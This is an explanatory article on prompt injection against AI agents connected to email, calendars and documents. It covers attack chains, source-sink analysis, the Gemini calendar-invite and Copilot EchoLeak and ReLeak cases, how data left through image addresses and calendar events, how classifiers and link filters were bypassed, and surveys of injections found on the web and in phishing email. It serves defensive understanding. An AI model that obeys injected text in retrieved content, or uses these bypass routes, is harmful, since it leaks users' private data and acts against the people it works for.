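# Prompt injection defence for AI agents connected to email, documents and calendars, and what injection detection products contribute

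## What a connected agent is and what prompt injection means

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). An attacker writes text that the software passes to the model along with its legitimate instructions, and the model follows the attacker's text as if it came from someone authorized to give instructions. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. According to Respan, a software vendor, it was still first in the August 2026 edition.

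A connected agent is a language model that can read from and act on a user's accounts, such as email, files and calendar. It is one kind of AI agent, a term with no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term for systems that pursue a goal for a user with the help of outside tools. The harm from misleading a model depends on what it can do, so someone who misleads a connected agent may get the contents of a mailbox, while someone who misleads a chatbot gets a bad answer.

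### The agent loop

Take a user who asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail and book a meeting with a colleague. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer: search mail, read a message, check the calendar, create an event, send a message.
2. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions. Here it names the mail search and gives this morning's date.
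3. Ordinary code in the application runs the search and gets back, say, twelve messages.
4. The application adds the text of those messages to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
5. The model produces another tool call, to look for a free half-hour in the calendar, and then another to create the event. The cycle repeats until the model returns a plain answer instead of a tool call.

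The model has no direct access to the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a request, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation. This matters for security because that software can reject the request.

Text written by strangers reaches the model at step 4, when it enters the context window, which is all the text the model can see at one time. In the loop that Anthropic documents, each new request includes the original messages, the model's earlier output and the tool results. The twelve emails are therefore still in the context window after the model has summarised them, when it chooses whom to invite and what to send. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document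 can corrupt such a memory and change the agent's behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated task.

A connector is the link through which an agent reads or changes data in an outside service. Developers used to need a custom connector for every new data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard, MCP, to replace them. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

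The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the software on the agent's side validate tool results before passing them to the model. Both are marked "should" rather than "must", so neither is mandatory. The specification does require servers to sanitise what their tools return. This requirement is clear enough for a database record but hard to meet for an email, where the harmful part may be an ordinary English sentence.

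### Why a stranger's email can pass for an instruction

Suppose one of the twelve messages comes from a stranger and, below a polite enquiry, asks the agent to collect certain private messages and forward them. The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same example. A human secretary would know that the employer had not written that request, but the model has less evidence of who wrote it.

The model does receive labels showing where text came from. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a tool call's result returning in a message whose role is "user", the same role as the person's own request, but in a block whose type marks it as a tool result. Other systems give tool results a separate role. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says that current agents usually have to combine trusted instructions and outside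 data into one input. The labels are tokens in that same input, so their effect depends on how much weight the model gives them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on neutral web text wrapped in each of five role labels in turn (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, tool output). Because the wording stayed the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as coming from the user. The result therefore depended almost entirely on how the text sounded rather than on its label.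 They found the same pattern for text that sounds like a user but carries a tool label, as the stranger's email does.

A probe shows what a model's internal state resembles, but this does not prove what the model acts on. Ye and colleagues also grouped 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data according to the probe's reading. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time in the lowest band and 70 percent in the highest, rising almost steadily in between. The reading is therefore at least a good predictor of whether an attack will succeed, and it is available before the model writes anything.

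### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which a sentence inside a passage for translation made the GPT-3 model print something else instead of the translation. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), because of the obvious parallel with SQL injection, which security engineers already knew.

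SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command and read or delete the data. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the visitor's text, which the database engine treats as a value, never as a command. Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one slot for the instructions and others for the data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

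The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its view in a similar way. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

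He agrees that prompt injection resembles SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. A piece of data has become an instruction, just as in SQL injection. But a database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, so engineers can enforce a separation between the two. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, which leaves no point at which to enforce that separation. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

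David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into acting for someone with lower privileges. Engineers can fix the classical kind, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it does. He says they should plan for whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the mail agent, that means assuming that the stranger can search the mailbox and send from it. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

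His "never" is the least certain part of the argument. Willison's pessimism concerned current architectures, and Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a technique called ASIDE that gives data tokens a different internal representation from instruction tokens, which is close to what Willison had asked for. Red Hat, a software company, considers ASIDE promising but not yet perfect, and adds that no foolproof protection exists. Prompt injection therefore has the same cause as SQL injection but, for now, no equivalent fix. The timing may also be similar. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already central to many websites, and David C fears that companies are likewise building language models into their products before breaches teach them better design.

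### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application and tries to override its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the agent will read later, to make it do something its user did not ask for. This attacker may have no access to the application.

In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection. They noted that when an application fetches outside text, the person prompting the model may be the victim, whereas earlier discussion had assumed that person was the attacker. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text on a web page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for example by email. The paper appeared within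 months of ChatGPT's release and already listed assistants that read mail, open personal data and send messages as the injected text directs. They also raised the possibility of a worm, since a mail program that can both read and send could pass the injected text on to the next inbox.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get a model to break its safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

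In practice, the terms are used more loosely than this. The Frontier Model Forum counts a user who overrides a system's guardrails as a direct injector, which includes many jailbreaks, and Ye and colleagues treat a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a higher authority. The distinction is still useful for connected agents because the two attacks usually involve different kinds of request. In a jailbreak, the user usually asks for something the model should refuse to anyone. An injected email may contain an instruction to forward a document, which the agent does every day for the user. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects would miss that instruction, because the problem is who wrote it.

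### How to measure attacks and defences

An injection detector is software that labels a piece of text as a likely injection or as harmless. Vendors often sell it as a "guardrail", meaning an automatic check on a model's input or output. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of real injections it lets through. A detector that flags 20 out of 2,000 harmless emails has a false positive rate of 1 percent. If it also lets through 5 out of 50 injections, its false negative rate is 10 percent. A buyer can learn little from one rate alone, because a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero but misses every injection.

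The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached. It can describe a whole agent, with or without a detector in front of it. CAISI measured it with AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, chat and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which has long been superseded, so the figures are now useful mainly as lessons about measurement.

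CAISI tested five attack tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57 percent on a single attempt. It rose to 80 percent when CAISI tried each attack 25 times, because a model's output varies from run to run. An attacker who works by email can usually make repeated attempts too.

The other lesson is that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety against adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the particular defence. The strongest attack that came with the framework worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to devise new attacks against this one model, and the best of them worked 81 percent of the time. The team developed its attacks on one set of user tasks and scored them on another, so it had not just fitted them to the test. The attacks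 also worked in the three simulated settings they were not designed for.

Defenders can intervene in the agent loop at three places. A detector can read the twelve emails before the model does and hold back or flag the suspicious one. Developers can train the model to resist instructions in tool results. Or the surrounding software can limit what the agent can do, for instance by refusing to send mail to an address the user has not approved, so that it matters less whether the model follows the malicious email's instructions. Detection and training both lower the odds that an attack succeeds. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone, and David C wants designers to put more of their effort into limits that do not depend on a language model's judgement. He also tells buyers of detection products to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look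 for those who understand how their product reduces it.

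## How text in an email, document or invitation becomes an action

A malicious email can lead to a forwarded document only if the agent retrieves the email, the model follows the instructions in it, and the software around the model carries out the resulting request. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps.

### The attack chain

The attacker first gets text into a place the agent reads, which is easy to do. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant, assuming that the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send a message or meeting invitation to it. The message or invitation has to get past the mail service's filters and reach a place the connector can access, but the victim does not have to open it.

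Next, the agent has to retrieve the text during an ordinary task. Some requests retrieve a whole list, so a question about this week's meetings brings in every event of the week, including the attacker's. Other requests start a search, which returns the attacker's text only if it looks relevant. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, uses search. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for material related to a question, then adds what it finds to the model's input. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

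Many RAG systems judge relevance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The system computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. It will therefore fetch an email about one subject mainly for questions near that subject, and an attacker who cannot guess what the user will ask may never get the text in front of the model. This gives users only limited protection, since Ravia's team got a single test email to come up for questions on various topics without knowing the details of Copilot's retrieval engine.

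Once the text is in the context window, the attack works only if the model treats it as an instruction. Ye and colleagues' probe showed that labels on outside data may have little effect, but the attack can still fail at this step. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that there is a "very good chance" that the model will comply. The model can also comply later. In several of the Gemini demonstrations, the assistant first listed the user's events as normal and took the harmful action only after the user's next message.

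The resulting tool call can do damage only if the agent has a suitable tool and permission to use it on the user's account, and the surrounding software runs the call without refusing it or asking the user. Some attacks need no tool call. If the model's answer contains an image address, the program that displays the answer may fetch the image automatically, which sends any private data in the address to whoever runs the server. This can happen even if the user never gave the agent permission to send anything.

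To steal data, an attacker must also get it to a place where they can read it, whereas an attack that only deletes a meeting is complete once the tool call runs.

An attack works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose the agent retrieves a malicious email in half of the mailboxes that receive it, the model follows its instructions one time in ten, and the software allows the resulting action four times in five. The attack then works in 4 percent of mailboxes (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8). An attacker who emails 1,000 people can expect to succeed with 40 of them, and Nassi and colleagues point out that sending the same item to more people takes almost no extra effort. Halving one of these probabilities would reduce the number of victims to 20, while reliably blocking the action would reduce it to zero, even if the model still followed the email's instructions.

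### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

Since before language models existed, security engineers have looked for such chains by listing the places where outside input enters a program and the operations that input must never control, then searching for paths between the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this method to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an action that does harm when misused, such as passing information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

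Whether an action is harmful depends on its context. An agent may send the quarterly figures to the finance director as part of its job, and the tool call that leaks them to a stranger may differ only in the address. Legitimate work can require the same tools as an attack, so a designer cannot simply remove the dangerous ones.

The number of paths also grows quickly as connectors are added. An agent with five sources (messages, attachments, invitations, shared files and web pages) and six sinks (sending, forwarding, deleting, creating an event, sharing a file and opening a link) has 30 possible source-sink pairs. A new connector that adds one source and one sink raises the total to 42, and some of the new pairs link services whose developers never considered each other's products.

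Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test that covers only data theft. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is the source, outward communication is the sink, and private data is what an attacker would steal.

An agent that can read and send email has all three without a second connector. The mailbox holds years of private correspondence, anyone who knows the address can add text to it, and the agent can write to any address. The loss may also extend beyond the mail, because many websites let people reset a password through a message to their inbox. Willison gives the example of a stranger asking an assistant to forward the reset messages and then delete them.

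Removing an agent's permission to send email helps less than it appears to. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send stolen data out, whether by calling another service, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. He considers the possible routes almost limitless. A connector labelled "read-only" on the settings page may therefore still be part of a working trifecta if the agent can also open web pages or if the chat window loads external images.

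The three parts often come from different products. Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole combination. A single tool can also provide all three. He cites an exploit against the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where an outsider would see them.

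Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. That would prevent data theft, but it would also rule out an assistant that can read and answer mail from outside, which is the product many people want. OpenAI leaves the combination in place and tries to ensure that sensitive information does not leave silently. The trifecta also does not cover sabotage, since an agent that cannot communicate outward can still delete a calendar or open a window if a stranger's text reaches it. Source and sink analysis is therefore more complete.

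### Email, invitations and shared files

Email is the most open of the three channels. Messages arrive without the recipient having to accept them, and Ravia reports that the attack on Copilot worked whoever the sender was. The attacker still needs the agent to retrieve the message, which is harder. A mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and a search for the budget will not normally return one about something else. A request to summarise the latest mail is much easier to exploit, because it retrieves whatever arrived last.

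Calendars hold fewer items, and people usually ask about them by date, so an agent asked about Thursday will read any invitation for Thursday, whatever the invitation is about. Google Calendar can be set to display invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. If it displays invitations from everyone, Gemini can read an invitation before the user has accepted it.

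Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, though they did not measure this. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, which could discourage some people from choosing it. The setting would also do little against attackers the user already knows, such as the boss, spouse and former friend on Nassi and colleagues' list of possible attackers.

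An attack through a shared file is slower to start than one through an email or invitation. Nassi and colleagues rate an attack's likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, where higher means more likely. Five cover the equipment, skill, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time the attack needs, and the sixth covers how much the user has to do. An attack triggered by a question about recent emails or meetings scores 2 for user interaction and 2.5 overall, which they class as "very likely". A question about recent Google Docs, their example of a rarer interaction, scores only 1. That lowers the average to 2.33, just below the 2.4 required for "very likely".

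That score is based on the assumption that an assistant reads files only when the user asks about them. Copilot searches stored files and internal sites as well as email, so any question can bring in a document. If an employee asks about the travel policy in June, the search might pick up a file that a supplier shared in March. The employee sees the answer and perhaps a list of references, but not the search itself. The file can be retrieved over a longer period than an email, and the employee is less likely to connect a strange result with something that arrived months earlier.

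The public evidence on documents is thinner than on the other two channels. Nassi, Cohen and Yair report that the title of a shared Google Doc can carry instructions into Gemini when the user asks about files, and they count shared documents among their three routes of attack. But they also write on their project website that they demonstrated all the paper's attacks with a calendar invitation. The evidence for the document route is therefore mainly that Gemini reads a file's title much as it reads an event's. Some further support comes from Willison's list of products that have leaked data through prompt injection, which includes NotebookLM (April 2024), Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents.

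### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi and Cohen are academics, and Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. They attacked Gemini on the web, on phones and inside Google Assistant, using only their own accounts, and recorded 14 scenarios on video. In the calendar attacks, the instructions were in the title of an invitation, and the user only had to ask about upcoming events. Since people do this several times a day, they call it a "1/2-click" attack, between one that needs a deliberate click and one that needs no action from the user.

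Some attacks affected only the calendar, where Gemini deleted or added an event. In others, an invitation led Gemini to switch on a boiler, open the windows of a flat, start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or use the phone's browser to reveal the user's location and leak emails and meeting details. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android, where Gemini had permission to open them.

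Google's design for Gemini should have made this harder. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns tasks to separate agents for mail, calendar, home devices and so on. Each agent has a separate context, and none can start another. But the calendar agent has to report the events it finds to the orchestrator, which can start any agent. That report included the attacker's text from the invitation, so separating the agents kept the text away from the home controls only until the calendar agent answered the user's question.

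"Invitation Is All You Need" rated 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risk. It rated every attack except phishing "very likely", so the result depends almost entirely on the impact assigned to each outcome. On its scale, a very likely attack is high-risk if its impact is at least "moderate", the rating given to turning on someone's boiler. The figure is a reasonable summary of what Gemini had permission to do, but it doesn't measure how often anyone would be attacked.

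Google's full statement, which the researchers reproduce on their website, calls the scenarios "theoretical", although videos show the attacks being carried out on a live product. The statement also lists substantial changes. Google now asks for user confirmation for more operations that involve Workspace data, device control or several applications at once. It improved the removal of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to test the protections, and had them in place for all users before the paper came out. The researchers estimate that such measures would reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

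Within months, another company, Miggo Security, found a way to attack Gemini through the same calendar. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported the disclosure on 19 January 2026, by which time Google had already dealt with the flaw. Here the instructions were in an invitation's description field and had no effect until the user asked Gemini about the schedule, as *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) explains. Gemini then created a new event containing summaries of the user's private meetings, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, and the event's participants could potentially read them.

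In this case, information got out through an ordinary calendar entry. Gemini did not have to send an email or open a web page, because an event that other people can see discloses whatever is written in it. Calendar assistants create events routinely, so this action is easy to overlook when listing risky ones. Çıtak reports that Google had a separate model looking for malicious instructions, and that it missed this invitation.

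Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, traced the problem to the feature itself. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that Gemini "automatically ingests and interprets event data to be helpful". An assistant that ignored event descriptions would be safer, but it could not tell the user what a meeting was about.

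### Email and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented email case is EchoLeak, which Microsoft tracks as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

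The researchers called the attack "zero-click". The employee did not have to open the email, click a link or even know that the message existed. But they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. The term can therefore give the false impression that the email acted on its own, although this requirement offered little protection to anyone who used Copilot daily.

An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, the emails and files it had fetched to answer the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The whole mailbox was not automatically exposed. But Copilot fetches what is relevant to the user's question, so an employee who asked about a confidential merger would have made the papers on that merger available to the attacker.

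Several protections stood in the way, and each of them failed:

- Microsoft ran classifiers meant to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. They did not flag the email, which read like instructions to its human recipient.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter did not recognise every way of writing a link.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses. One of the approved Microsoft services would itself fetch content from elsewhere, and so passed the data on.
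- Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer. The researchers were able to keep the malicious email off that list, so the employee had no sign of where the trouble came from.

The researchers needed several attempts to make the attack practical. The first version required the employee to click a link. They then found that an image would load without a click, but their first way past the browser's list required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The final version went through Microsoft Teams and required neither step. A vendor that assessed the first version might reasonably have called it a minor problem that depended on a careless user.

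Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. He argues that a precise category allows a precise defence. For example, programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from other memory errors. The argument has some merit, because a rule about where text came from does not depend on recognising malicious wording. But Ravia's employer was offering a product against scope violations, which is a reason for caution about his statement that existing public guardrails did not address them.

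He also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could have used. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short post about the disclosure, considered it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, with the familiar trifecta behind it. Both descriptions are fair, because the principle was old but the researchers had used it to get past the defences of a widely used office product without needing the user's help. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, recommends changes at more than one point in the chain, including better input filtering, isolation of text from different origins, and tighter control of output.

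According to Ravia, no administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers. Criminals have not necessarily tried the attacks that researchers have shown to be possible.

Microsoft patched the flaw, but researchers kept finding others in Copilot. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files, as The Next Web reported. Microsoft rated it critical and assigned it CVE-2026-42824. The attack began when someone clicked a specially made link to a genuine microsoft.com address, so unlike the earlier attack, it didn't need a malicious email for Copilot to retrieve. A detector that checks only the content an agent retrieves would not have checked that link.

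The next disclosure was much closer to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, described three more zero-click chains in Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, whose AI research group is the former Aim Labs. As in EchoLeak, an attacker sent an email, the employee left it unread, and Copilot retrieved it while handling a legitimate request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three different ways for data to leave: the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation said that the sandbox, the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code, blocked outbound traffic, but in this case it failed to do so.

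Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and benefits from that conclusion, but the facts support much of it. More than a year after the EchoLeak patch, instructions in an unread email from outside could still get past Microsoft's defences and reach Copilot.

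Willison noticed in 2025 that vendors usually fixed these flaws promptly, and usually by blocking the route through which data left the system. This is a sensible emergency repair because it stops the theft at once and does not depend on the model's judgement. But the model remains as easy to mislead as before, so the next researcher needs to find only one route that the vendor has missed. A single kind of email could send data out of Copilot by three separate routes, which suggests that Copilot, at least, still had some that were not blocked.

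## What has been found in real inboxes and on real web pages

Researchers attacked Gemini and Copilot to show that such attacks were possible. It is harder to tell whether criminals attack connected agents in the same way, because most public figures count the injections people have found, not those that agents have obeyed. Scanning web pages or emails reveals only the injected text. Evidence that an injection worked would be in the logs of the agents that read it, which companies rarely publish.

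### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed public count of injections on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its instructions, and got 27,860 matches. Because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, two reviewers sorted the matches with the help of grouping rules. More than half were false alarms. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

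The paper's headline figure of 15,387 is higher because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched these directly for the phrases, so the extra results add examples but don't show how common injections are.

Few of the injections were attempts at theft. The researchers labelled each one by its aim, sometimes giving it more than one label:

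| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Make automated visitors reveal that they are AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract confidential data | 13 |

In the Common Crawl results, site operators had placed 81 percent of the injections themselves. Many were apparently trying to keep AI companies from collecting their content. This is still prompt injection, but it poses little danger beyond a spoiled summary to someone whose agent reads the page.

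Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so the injections they found were bound to resemble the list they started from. This limits what can be concluded from their finding that 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections, and they suggest that defenders concentrate on those templates. The search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like instructions to its human recipient. It could also miss injections in other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show an injection only to AI visitors. The researchers therefore call their figure a lower bound.

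To test whether models would follow the injected text, they gave 13 models the pages surrounding 100 different injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8 percent of runs, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed it in 0.6 percent of runs across all formats. In six runs a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured the effect on summaries, not on an agent's actions. It also doesn't show whether any agent in use has followed an injection on one of these pages.

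Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It looked for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people do a final check. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google classed injections that tried to steal data or destroy files as malicious, and this category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

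Google did not publish the number of pages behind that percentage, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The monthly archives also vary from 2 to 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it allowed for this. The direction of the trend is therefore more informative than its size. Google describes the data-theft attempts as few and unsophisticated, saw little use of the techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and reports no case of an agent following injected instructions.

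### Injections in email

Outsiders cannot search private mailboxes the way Khodayari and colleagues searched the web, so the evidence on email comes mainly from companies that sell email protection. These companies tend to describe individual campaigns without saying how many messages they scanned.

Even a company with access to real email can mistake other messages for prompt injections. Microsoft (2026) looked for hidden injections by searching email for a set of invisible characters that can carry concealed text. The simplest search also flagged the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emoji, which contain the same characters, so Microsoft refined it. On 9 February 2026 the number of matches rose sharply, but these messages were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past ordinary filters, not to attack AI.

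Most injections found in real email have targeted AI security tools rather than the user's assistant. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security, which sells email security, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they were seeing tried to make such a tool judge a malicious email harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025 with hidden text instructing the scanner to classify it as benign. If this kind of attack works, the phishing email reaches the inbox, but a person still has to fall for it.

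Some of the hidden text contains no instructions. IT Brew reports on phishing emails padded with invisible passages about sportswear or a love story, meant to make the message look innocent to a filter. The observer it interviewed had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in one week and said, "We did not see it work." Inconsistent terminology makes such reports harder to compare. Sublime Security's product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for attacks on security filters and "direct" for attacks on email agents, although attacks on email agents are usually called indirect injections.

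In October 2026, two companies reported emails that did target assistants. Barracuda, which also sells email security, published its findings on 7 October. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, and hidden text that could make the reader's assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

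This attack needs no tool call, so withdrawing the assistant's permission to send mail would not help. The assistant only has to write a misleading summary, and the employee then opens the attachment. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that complied.

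Sublime observed the campaign on 22 October and reported it four days later, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes it in detail. The emails went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They included invoices for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity company, an expiring discount, and an invented earlier conversation. All of this is standard invoice fraud. The new part was an instruction to email agents, which the attackers hid using both invisible formatting and characters that mail programs do not display.

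The instruction was for the agent to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the recipient's own company. Trent says this could be enough to put the invoice into a payment queue, or in front of a colleague who expects such messages. Agents that handle invoices routinely forward them like this. A rule against sending mail to strangers would not stop it because the email stays inside the company, and Willison's lethal trifecta would not cover it because no secret leaks.

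Sublime recognised the emails by combining several signs, including the hidden text, the invisible characters, a financial request from an unknown sender and the false conversation. It then tried the injection on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an injection and advised reporting the email. Trent does not say how many messages there were or how many companies were targeted, and does not report any case of a customer's agent forwarding an invoice. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now write instructions for email agents, but it does not show that they have made money by doing so.

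There are a few reports of actual victims. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no obvious reason to choose a low figure. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that hidden instructions on malicious websites caused agents to make unauthorised payments in two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary, which names no victim, agent or sum of money, so it is weak evidence that an agent in real use obeyed such instructions.

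### Why OWASP still ranks prompt injection first

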